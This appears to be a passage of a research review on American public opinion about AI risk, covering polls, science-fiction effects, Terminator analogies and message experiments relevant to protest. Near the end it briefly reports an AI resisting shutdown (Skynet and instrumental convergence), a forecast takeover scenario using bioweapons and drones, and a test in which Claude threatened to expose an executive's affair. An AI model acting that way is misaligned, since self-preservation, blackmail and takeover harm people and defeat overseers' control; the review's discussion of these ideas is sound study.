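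Small changes in wording affect these rankings too. In *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026), Kiley, Shepard and colleagues at Pew reported that 84% of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote. In *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*, Khatib (2026) reported that 50% of voters called it "extremely important", but mistakenly described Pew's 84% in the same words. If changing one adverb can shift the economy's figure that much, the 30% for data centres and the 35% for AI cannot go in the same ranking. Kiley and colleagues also highlighted democracy, health care, education, immigration and foreign policy as issues that majorities considered important, but did not highlight AI.

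Local data centres were the AI issue that clearly gained ground in 2026. In August, PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* (2026) described opposition to them as uniting otherwise divided voters. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8% liked such officials. The share of people who told Quinnipiac they opposed a data centre in their own community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. In March, most of these opponents gave electricity costs and water use as reasons, and 41% gave noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so respondents could not choose fear of what AI might do.

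*The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey by Punchbowl News, found that only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI and data centres together to be among voters' top three issues in November, while 93% expected inflation and the cost of living to be. The staffers were guessing what voters would care about, and by October they would probably have guessed higher for AI.

On this evidence, AI was still a low priority in the autumn compared with the economy, health care and the war. There is less support for the claim that hardly anyone treats it as a leading issue, since a third of adults is a lot of people. No poll here ranked extinction risk separately from jobs, data centres and everything else people mean by AI. All the polls took place before the election on 3 November, so they cannot show what has happened since.

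### Why people might expect extinction and vote on something else

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. He said he could do nothing to control AI.

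A single interview can't show how common this is, and reporters choose the most colourful quotes. But Theusch touched on three of the usual explanations for why people can believe AI could end humanity without treating it as a leading issue: they borrow the belief from films, they care more about what affects them personally, and they don't know what they could do. Two other explanations are that people make up their answers on the spot and that they avoid thinking about death.

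Which explanation is right matters for protest. If people make up their answers during the interview, they may have almost no prior attitude when they see a protest, and Ruthenis's worry about first impressions would apply to them after all. If they have a settled belief but don't know how to act on it, a protest might show them a way.

None of these polls asked people what they had watched, so they cannot directly test whether concern about AI comes from films. The closest evidence is a 2023 YouGov question, on which 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, a danger that most people know from fiction. Films could therefore account for some of the 46% who were concerned about AI. They do not easily explain why 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did. Using AI may make people more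 worried about it, or the difference may come from age, since 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or older.

There is better evidence that some people make up their answers on the spot. YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race before mentioning any causes, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. But 66% were then concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. Anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race should also be concerned about its end, so at least 23% of respondents gave inconsistent answers. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than the general category it belongs to. For AI, the gap was only three points, which could be chance.

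People who make up an answer may still draw on a film, so the two explanations are compatible. The matching results of YouGov's two polls in April 2023 do not rule out improvised answers, because people could change their answers while the total stayed the same. To find out whether they do, a pollster would have to interview the same people twice, a few weeks apart.

**Avoiding thoughts of death.** Some psychologists think that people push away reminders that they will die. Voters who expect extinction might therefore avoid the subject of AI and rank it lower than other voters do. The Argument's poll shows no sign of this, but rounding could hide it. A stronger objection to this explanation is that people show a similar gap between general expectations and personal worry about risks that don't involve death. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 70% of adults thought AI would reduce the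 number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete.

**No sense of personal stake.** The figures on jobs fit this explanation well, as do those in Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026). Forty per cent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. Human extinction would affect respondents too, so in that case the danger must feel remote. Jain argued that it stays theoretical until people see the effects of AI in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. He compared this with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer in the 2022 elections until the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it.

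The Argument's poll offers some support for this. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. The anger about data centres also fits, since people can see the building and the electricity bill.

Many people seem to know roughly what they want the government to do about AI, but they lack a party to vote for. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither, according to Labow. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party's policies on AI. People who see no useful difference between the candidates have little reason to call AI a voting issue, however much it frightens them.

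AI could also have ranked low in any of these polls because other things were going badly, even if people thought about AI more than before. Khatib reported that petrol prices rose by 9.1% in September and that energy cost 20.4% more than a year earlier, while the country was at war with Iran.

The polls are most useful as evidence against explanations that apply only to extinction. People also separate general expectations from personal worries when the subject is jobs, so neither films nor the fear of death can fully explain why they do this. The polls cannot separate the effect of having no personal stake from the effect of having no way to act, because data centres give residents both a stake and a way to act. Residents see the effects for themselves and can vote out the councillor who approved the building. A researcher could try to test the two explanations separately by telling some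 voters how AI might affect their own family, telling others about a candidate with a plan to regulate it, and then asking everyone to rank the issues.

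## Does science fiction change what people believe about AI?

Ed Finn argued in The New York Times that people worry too much about rogue machines, partly because of stories about killer robots. For the stories to have this effect, people would have to form beliefs about the real world from stories they know are made up. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen.

### How people could pick up a belief from a film

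Psychologists call absorption in a story narrative transportation, and they think it leaves people less able, and less inclined, to argue back. Someone watching *2001* is busy wondering whether the astronaut will get back into the ship after HAL locks him out, while someone reading an argument in a newspaper can stop at any line and object to it. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested the idea with a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The most absorbed readers noticed the fewest false notes and agreed most with beliefs that fitted the story, such as the belief that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. It made little difference whether the researchers presented the story as fact or fiction.

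Viewers may also dismiss an idea as fiction right after a film but, some weeks later, remember the idea and not its source. Markus Appel and Tobias Richter gave 81 people either a story that contained false statements about the real world or an unrelated story. People who had read the false statements were more likely to believe them, and the effect was larger when the researchers waited two weeks before asking. But these were minor claims that readers had little reason to question. In a film about a computer that exterminates humanity, the least believable claim is central to the plot, so viewers are more likely to question it.

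Repetition could matter more than any single story. In the 1970s, George Gerbner and his colleagues proposed that people who watch a lot of television expect the real world to resemble it, and so overestimate violent crime. Later researchers applied the theory to particular genres. On this view, someone who has seen thirty films about dangerous robots may expect robots to be dangerous without thinking of any one film. The effects are usually small. A review of five decades of research on the theory found an average correlation of about 0.1, so viewing accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in people's answers.

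In 2017, international relations scholars J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave combined several of these ideas into one theory. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) quotes their argument at length. They argued that people build a coherent picture from a whole story, including the fiction, rather than keeping only the facts. People later draw on this "synthetic experience" much as they would on a memory or a textbook, and it can even displace facts from other sources. If Daniel and Musgrave are right, fiction should have an especially strong influence on beliefs about AI catastrophe because, as Drezner noted, people have hardly any real examples of it.

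Their main example was Tom Clancy, the best-selling author of Cold War thrillers. Ronald Reagan read Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*, about a conventional war between the superpowers in Europe, to prepare for his Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev. He also recommended it to Margaret Thatcher as a picture of Soviet intentions. Senator Dan Quayle quoted it as proof that anti-satellite weapons were useful.

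Other scholars doubted that such anecdotes prove much. In *Popular Culture Matters*, a symposium on the theory (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), David Sylvan pointed out that politicians may have read Clancy because they already agreed with him. Valerie Hudson asked how anyone could trace the influence of one story on people who have taken in hundreds, many of them contradictory. Daniel and Musgrave had already conceded that any single text would probably have only a slight effect across a whole population. In their reply, they suggested that experiments could put limits on the size of that effect.

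### An experiment on killer robots

In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a study about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners who want to ban these weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using film images to frighten the public.

Carpenter had tested part of this accusation in a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. Overall, 55% opposed the development of autonomous weapons, including 39% who opposed it strongly. Half the respondents read a question in dry military language, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". A second question described the campaign either as one to ban "fully autonomous weapons" or as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Carpenter reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. The campaigners' label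 did not frighten people into agreeing with them, nor did it make people take the issue less seriously, as one reader of the blog had feared.

In the 2018 experiment, Young and Carpenter again varied the label. They also gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television series, several about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the respondents answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards. Anyone who had just ticked *The Terminator* would presumably have it in mind when asked about the weapons. If film images shape opinion whenever something reminds people of them, the respondents who saw the list first should have been more hostile to the weapons.

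Young and Carpenter explained in Good Authority that neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the people who had seen the most science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and they were even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first.

One of the two findings about fans is only a correlation, and fans might oppose the weapons for reasons unrelated to films, such as knowing more about technology. For the other, Young and Carpenter randomly chose who saw the film questions first, so if fans in that half were more opposed, the cause was either the reminder or chance. Chance is a serious possibility in so small a group. If a tenth of the sample were keen fans (an invented figure), each half would have about 50 of them, and chance alone can easily produce a gap of 15 percentage points between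 groups of that size.

The result for the whole sample is more reliable, though it doesn't prove that reminders have no effect. With 500 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a shift of five or six points. Still, the result makes it unlikely that films are the main reason most Americans opposed these weapons.

When Young and Carpenter asked respondents an open question about the reasons for their views on autonomous weapons, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave philosophical, moral or tactical objections. In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, Carpenter reported that opposition was strongest among the highly educated, the well-informed and people in the military, who can base their opinions on much more than films. Opinion also seems to depend on how a weapon would operate. According to *Does the public support the usage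 of autonomous weapons?*, American experiments suggest that support varies with the context, and the experiments' frequent use of "terrorist" targets may have raised it. Support would vary less with the target if people were reacting out of a general dread of killer robots.

A good objection is that the experiment had no comparison group unfamiliar with the Terminator, since nearly every American adult has come across it somewhere, even if only in a newspaper. If films had frightened everybody equally decades ago, fans and non-fans would give similar answers and a reminder would add nothing. People might also have absorbed a fear from films and later found respectable reasons for it without realizing it. The experiment tests whether seeing more films or getting a fresh reminder changes opinion, but it cannot show what Americans would think of autonomous weapons if nobody had ever made a film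 about them.

### Why science-fiction fans tend to like AI

In a University of Delaware survey of about 1,900 American adults in March 2020, people who often watched science fiction were more favourable to AI than those who did not watch it. UDaily's *Artificial intelligence* reports that 67% of frequent viewers supported developing AI, compared with 55% of non-viewers. Frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to do society more good than harm. If films taught people to fear AI, we would expect frequent viewers to be the most afraid. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found the result fascinating because films so often portray AI as a menace.

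Frequent viewers of science fiction also tend to be more supportive of technologies that do not exist yet. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about uploading human minds to computers and about terraforming, which means altering another planet so that people can live on it. After allowing for age, sex, education and other differences, support for mind uploading was about 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale among people who watched science fiction nearly every day than among those who hardly watched it at all. The gap for terraforming was about half a point, and it seemed to depend on how immersed people felt while watching. The support for mind uploading is surprising because fiction about it can be horrifying. In one episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a digital copy of a man is electrocuted over and over.

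A frightening story may still make a technology look possible and interesting, and that interest can turn into support, even among fans who expect the technology to do harm. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,035 Americans about AI programs that make pictures, found that people who watched science fiction were more likely to support AI art and also more likely to believe that these programs would take jobs.

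Science fiction portrays both dangerous and benign robots. Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) argued that even American stories about armed robots include many benign robots, which people forget when they worry about autonomous weapons. So a fan could oppose those weapons, as in Young and Carpenter's experiment, and still look forward to having a robot like Data, the gentle android in *Star Trek*.

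None of these correlations can show that science fiction *causes* people to like AI. People who already like technology may choose to watch films about it. Something else could also produce both the viewing and the support. Suppose that 70% of men and 50% of women support developing AI, whatever they watch, and that men make up 70% of frequent viewers but only 30% of non-viewers. Then 64% of frequent viewers would support AI, compared with 56% of non-viewers, a gap of eight points, even though the films had no effect on anyone. (These figures are invented, but men really were more favourable to AI in the Delaware survey.)

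The Delaware researchers' own analysis suggests that other differences between viewers and non-viewers explain much of the gap in support for AI. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the March 2020 survey. After they adjusted for sex, education, interest in technology news and more than a dozen other differences, viewing no longer had a statistically significant relationship with support for AI. The adjustment may go too far, because films could make people interested in technology news, and adjusting for that interest would then hide a real effect of films.

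Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn to see whose opinions had changed. This is better evidence about causes than a single survey, because attitudes people already held in March cannot explain a change after March. Science-fiction viewing on its own did not predict any change, but following technology news predicted a shift in favour of AI of up to about a third of a point on a five-point scale.

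Watching science fiction mattered only in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the model predicted autumn support of 2.89 (on a 0–4 scale) for fans and 2.30 for people who did not watch science fiction. But among fans, it predicted 1.77 for those who regularly talked about new technology with friends, family or colleagues, and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggested that the mostly positive news coverage of the time made friendly film robots seem more plausible, while people preferred to talk about the frightening ones.

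These explanations are reasonable, but the researchers had not predicted the direction of the result and came up with the one about conversation after seeing it. All the combinations together explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's autumn attitudes, and over a third of the original respondents did not take part in the second interview. I would not expect all of these patterns to appear again in a new survey.

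In the March interviews, 11% of people mentioned science fiction when asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI. That is a much larger share than in the British survey by Cave and colleagues, which suggests that some film images went unreported there because of how the question was worded. But only 35 of the 1,936 Americans named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and 56 mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world.

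Frequent film viewers were no more likely than other people to describe AI as dangerous or out of control, although they should have been if people got their fear of AI mainly from films. People who mentioned a film or a fictional robot were also no more hostile to AI than people who did not.

### Pictures of the Terminator

The March 2020 survey also contained an experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021). Every respondent read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could make life better and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements, and the rest read neither. The researchers also randomly assigned people to see no pictures, pictures of the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, pictures of friendly-looking real robots, or pictures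 of a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a murderous robot from a superhero film.

The pictures had no significant effect by themselves. Average support for AI was 2.59 out of 4 among people who read the hopeful statement, 2.41 among those who read the frightening one, and 2.50 among those who read neither. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening statements was statistically significant.

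Words and pictures had a small combined effect. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read about the end of humanity and saw the film villains. It was highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful statement and saw Alexa and Siri. This difference of about half a point overstates the effect because it compares the two most extreme of sixteen groups, which will always look far apart. Bingaman and colleagues thought that people might need a written statement to know what to conclude from a picture of a Terminator.

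This matters for protest because a placard often combines a picture with a slogan. A picture of a metal skull may do little to change a passer-by's opinion of AI on its own, but it might do slightly more with the words "AI could kill us all" underneath. Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI straight after a single brief exposure, so their experiment does not show how long the effect lasts, or whether someone who becomes warier of AI also thinks better of the protester.

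### What one film can do

Researchers have also studied whether a single film about a catastrophe changes people's opinions. The best-known cases are two films that reached large audiences, one about nuclear war and one about climate change.

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Supporters of a nuclear freeze hoped it would win people over, and conservatives feared it would. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions about nuclear policy. Most viewers presumably already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. The film showed the horror vividly, but not whether a freeze or a stronger arsenal was more likely to prevent a war.

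Reagan saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". A film can affect a powerful viewer even if it hardly changes public opinion, but the diary entry does not show that the film changed Reagan's policy.

*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming brings on an ice age within days, seems to have made its viewers more concerned about the climate. In a survey by Anthony Leiserowitz after its release, 83% of Americans who had seen the film were at least somewhat concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. Part of that gap may exist because people who already worried about the climate were more likely to see the film. Even if the film caused the whole gap, it would have raised concern nationally by only about one percentage point, because only about one adult in ten saw it in the cinema.

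In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema-goers before and after they saw the same film. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, at least in the short term, but less likely to believe that climate change would cause extreme events. They had trouble telling the science from the invention, and some may have come to see such disasters as fictional. A film about AI could likewise make people more anxious while making the danger seem less realistic, and a survey with only one question would miss one of these effects.

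There is less evidence of this kind about AI. In one experiment, participants watched either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a different film. The robot film gave them a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are, which was associated with feeling more connected to such robots and more open to them. This shows that a film can make machines less alarming, but it provides little evidence about the effect of *The Terminator*. Jones's experiments in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) don't settle the question either, because they tested how dystopian fiction affects political attitudes, including approval of radical action.

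It is unclear how long any effect lasts. Appel and Richter's readers were more convinced after two weeks than at first, but years may pass between seeing *The Terminator* and meeting a protester. A belief that grows while people forget its source could also fade once they hear better information, and most people now hear about AI constantly.

### Do films govern opinion on AI?

This evidence counts against the strong claim that the public fears AI because of films. If that claim were true, we would expect people who watch more science fiction to be more hostile to AI, reminders of killer robots to increase opposition, and pictures of the Terminator to reduce support. None of these patterns appeared in the American population as a whole. The exceptions are small effects among keen fans or when a film image is combined with a message in words.

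However, Young and Carpenter's experiment and the main Delaware surveys took place before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. AI was then an abstract subject for most people, so films should have had more influence than they do now that many people use a chatbot every day. But a film about a scheming computer may seem more realistic to someone whose own computer can hold a conversation. These older results cannot show whether films now have more influence or less.

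The studies also measured support for AI or for weapons, but not how likely people thought human extinction was. Films could have the most influence on that belief. Someone could get the idea from *The Terminator* that machines might kill everyone and still want the government to fund AI research.

Films may matter more among people who work on AI policy than among the public. ICDS's *On Science Fiction and Warfare* (2018) claimed that it was only a small exaggeration to call all security researchers science-fiction fans. If Young and Carpenter were right that reminders of films affect keen fans, then officials, journalists and campaigners might be among the people whom film images influence most. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* studied this influence among campaigners. All three groups also help to decide how the public hears about a protest, so their reactions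 to it matter too.

These results suggest that film images have little influence on the public. If so, the images would do little to soften the effect of a protest.

A film can affect how people see protesters even if they do not believe the film. Someone who thinks *The Terminator* is nonsense will not worry about AI because of it, but a crowd with placards about human extinction may remind him of the film and lead him to decide that the protesters are talking nonsense too.

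## Does a likeness to film make a warning easier to grasp or easier to dismiss?

In March 2021, the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked fellow journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger from AI was real. Piper answered that AI risk doesn't look much like the films. Piper said that stories about robots that hate humanity had damaged work on the problem, because people who think of those robots will find the whole idea ridiculous.

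skluug, a pseudonymous writer who quoted this exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, would have answered yes, apart from the time travel. In skluug's view, the case for worrying about AI comes down to two claims: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. The same two claims make a good film plot, so a speaker who disowns the film throws away something the listener already understands. If the speaker then describes machines exterminating humanity, the listener may wonder what the difference is, or suspect the speaker of hiding something.

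Yglesias agreed in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He suggested that an AI safety researcher who is asked at a party whether the job is about the Terminator should say "Basically!" and then explain that the worry is about the story's national defense computer deciding that humanity is the threat, not about androids with shotguns. He wasn't sure, though, that it matters whether the general public understands the problem.

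Neither writer had data on how listeners react. skluug's best example was the campaign to protect the Earth from asteroids. The philosopher Toby Ord recalled that people saw a comet hit Jupiter, that the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* drew wide attention, and that asteroid work then won lasting support from both American parties. But the films followed a real collision that was in the news, so this example can't show how much they contributed. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

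### How much of the argument is in the films?

Whether the comparison misleads people depends partly on how closely the first two Terminator films match what researchers fear.

| | In the films | In arguments about real AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat | AI could harm people because they stand in the way of its goals |
| Bodies | Androids take up most of the screen time | A dangerous AI would not need a body |
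| Consciousness | Skynet "becomes self-aware" just before the war | The argument does not depend on it |
| Speed | Skynet turns on people within weeks of going online | Some researchers expect a sudden takeover, others think different routes more likely |
| Who wins | People, after decades of war | Probably the AI, if it is much more intelligent than people |

The usual objection to comparing AI risk with science fiction films is that the films' machines are malicious, and it is the weakest objection. In a 2018 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI, the podcaster Sam Harris called the idea of spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear". But as skluug pointed out, Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, doesn't hate anyone. In the second film, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fires missiles at Russia because it knows that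 the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies at home. skluug suspected that critics were thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague.

Skynet's behaviour illustrates fairly well what researchers call instrumental convergence. Systems with very different goals would have reason to do some of the same things, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and removes whatever could stop it.

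Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* raised a deeper objection, which applies even to a Skynet that doesn't hate humans. It argued that AI has no instinct to survive or dominate because it never went through natural selection, which gave animals their survival instinct. People connect intelligence with dominance because they are primates. If they had evolved from elephants, they might connect it with cooperation, since female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy.

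The objection works against a machine that seeks power for its own sake. But instrumental convergence doesn't require an instinct, because a system built to shoot down missiles can't do so after someone has switched it off. The disagreement then depends on another claim in the Scientific American article, that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. The article cited Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people or let them come to harm. Yglesias quoted a reply that a machine obeying the law strictly would have to interfere constantly to prevent the smallest risks, while one obeying it loosely would need human judgment to know when it applied.

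A better reason to avoid comparing AI to the Terminator films is that they show the threat as a robot with a human body. Yglesias admitted that people who saw the films once, twenty years ago, mostly remember Arnold Schwarzenegger getting into fights. They may see no danger in software that only produces text, or may think that people can stay safe by not building androids.

But some serious forecasts also contain killer machines. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quoted a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In it, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and then sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. A reader could reasonably say that this sounds like a film.

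The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than the Terminator. He described a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which people come to rely on AI systems that seek influence, and society breaks down when the systems fail. But skluug objected that Matthews took "influence" to mean powers of persuasion. Christiano had already said that the article made this mistake and that control of the military was a central example of the influence he meant. So even this gentler-sounding scenario partly resembles *The Terminator*.

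The films mislead most in their endings. skluug conceded that people have a fair chance against Skynet, which would make the real risk "worse than Terminator". Someone who expects a long war that humanity can win may see no need to act until the machines attack, but the people giving the warnings think that would be too late.

The second film also shows its heroes trying to destroy the research that leads to Skynet. Yglesias thought this plan would fail in reality, because the American military would continue the research for fear of falling behind Russia and China. In the third film, the heroes learn that they have only delayed Skynet. Yglesias's imaginary researcher therefore adds that blowing up the company won't work. Nonviolent protesters have an even better reason to add this, since a listener who accepts the comparison might otherwise expect them to act like the films' heroes.

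### Engineers, officials and everyone else

Several people who replied to skluug thought the right answer depends on who is asking. One pointed out that machine-learning engineers and policy officials are busy and quickly decide which ideas are worth considering. Many already doubt the risk, and a film comparison could make them think the speaker got the idea from a film. Another had found that listeners easily set aside time travel and androids, and that the Terminator made the danger feel more real to them. skluug accepted that the comparison could attract some audiences and put off others.

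There is some evidence that specialists dislike film stories about AI. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study, participants complained that popular culture polarises opinion and distracts the public from what AI can currently do. One said that superintelligence scenarios are easy to talk about because they are vivid, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. These interviews don't show that specialists would reject a warning *because* it resembled a film, since someone who thinks present harms are more urgent might reject it anyway.

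Yglesias cited a BBC article in which AI researchers complained that the Terminator films give the public misplaced fears. He argued that if complacent researchers find the films so annoying, worried ones should use them. His argument assumes that the films do frighten people, but Young and Carpenter's experiment on autonomous weapons gave little support to that assumption.

### Film jokes in the campaign against killer robots

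Charli Carpenter has studied how professionals use these images. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading figures in the campaign to ban autonomous weapons and attended its main events. Carpenter's shorter articles about the campaign describe film references as helpful in some settings and harmful in others.

The argument that a likeness to science fiction can help a warning began with a debate among legal bloggers in January 2013. Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, argued for caution about the weapons by posting a satirical video full of science fiction. In Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013), Carpenter suggested that such jokes can ease the tension in an argument and remind opponents that they belong to the same nerdy crowd. Carpenter was still looking for a theory and offered this as a hunch. The jokes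 probably work best among people who already treat one another as colleagues, as the bloggers did, and protesters blocking the entrance to an AI company are in a different position.

The harm came before there was a campaign. According to Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), also by Carpenter, a group of scientists and philosophers asked disarmament organisations for help, but were turned down because of the hype around killer robots. The organisations worried that people would see the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. They did not launch a campaign until 2013, six years after scientists first raised the alarm.

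Their worry was reasonable. When experts and governments met at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014, supporters of the weapons mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* to dismiss the campaign as hype, though no campaigner had mentioned either film on the floor. One expert opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

The campaigners responded by adopting the insult and calling themselves the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, compared the name to armour. He said science fiction would be on people's minds even if nobody mentioned it, so it was better to bring it up and then move on to the real world. The campaign said in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator, and its mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. In reports for governments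 and military lawyers, it wrote about "fully autonomous weapons" and the laws of war. It gave the public something like skluug's answer and officials something like Piper's.

It is hard to tell how much the film images delayed the campaign. The organisations may have had other reasons to wait, and campaigners' memories of an old refusal are difficult to check. Governments were discussing the weapons at the UN about a year after the campaign began. If the images did cause the delay, they did so by making professionals afraid of ridicule. They don't seem to have put off the public, since Americans opposed the weapons just as much under either name.

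### Which warnings move people?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that talk of extinction fails to mobilise people, partly because films have led them to associate an AI takeover with superhero villains. Their experiment tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition.

A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 asked 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages picked at random and chose the strongest and the weakest. Messages about jobs did best overall and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though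 it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method works well for separating messages that people would all rate highly if asked about each one alone. But the scores are relative, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Suppose that 60% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 50% after reading about extinction (both figures are invented). Extinction could easily finish last even though half the people who read about it would sign. Jobs could also finish first and still persuade hardly anyone. To measure how persuasive each message is, the researchers would have needed to show each person only one and compare their responses with those of people who saw none.

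Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. A single message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the score for mental health. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as strongest about as often as weakest. Three different messages about extinction might have done better too. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, so even jobs, the winning theme, may not lead many people to protest.

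The experiment can't show that films were to blame, because nobody was asked about them. Trippenbach and colleagues also blamed the fear of death, people's poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of a personal connection to the danger, and a ranking can't separate these causes. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although they also remind people of death and their subject is just as familiar from films. This counts slightly against both the film explanation and the fear-of-death explanation.

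### Headlines about extinction

A warning that ranks last in a comparison could still change what people believe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep them consistent.

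The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points, but this was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If most people dismissed extinction warnings as film fantasy, the headlines should have had no effect or made people more sceptical. Some people may have reacted that way, but too few to cancel out the others.

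Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Critics still say it does. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that those who present a choice between apocalypse and redemption are asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons.

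The experiments showed no consistent sign that extinction headlines distracted readers from present harms. In the second experiment, people who saw these headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Participants in that experiment also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

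*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) noted that this result doesn't settle whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise or regulation. A parliament with time for only one AI bill could still neglect present harms, even if every voter worries about both those harms and extinction.

### Human-sounding machines and frightening texts

Films usually give machines human qualities, and critics have accused writers of doing the same when they say that an AI program "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes people's views. They analysed 815 responses from Americans without a background in computer science. Most participants read neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, written in either human-sounding or more mechanical language.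 The wording made little or no difference to their opinions.

A separate group of 97 people read excerpts from three published texts about the dangers of AI: an overview of catastrophic risks, a news report about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of tests in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. This group's views did change. On five-point scales, their average rating of AI's impact on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing from 2.17 to 1.85.

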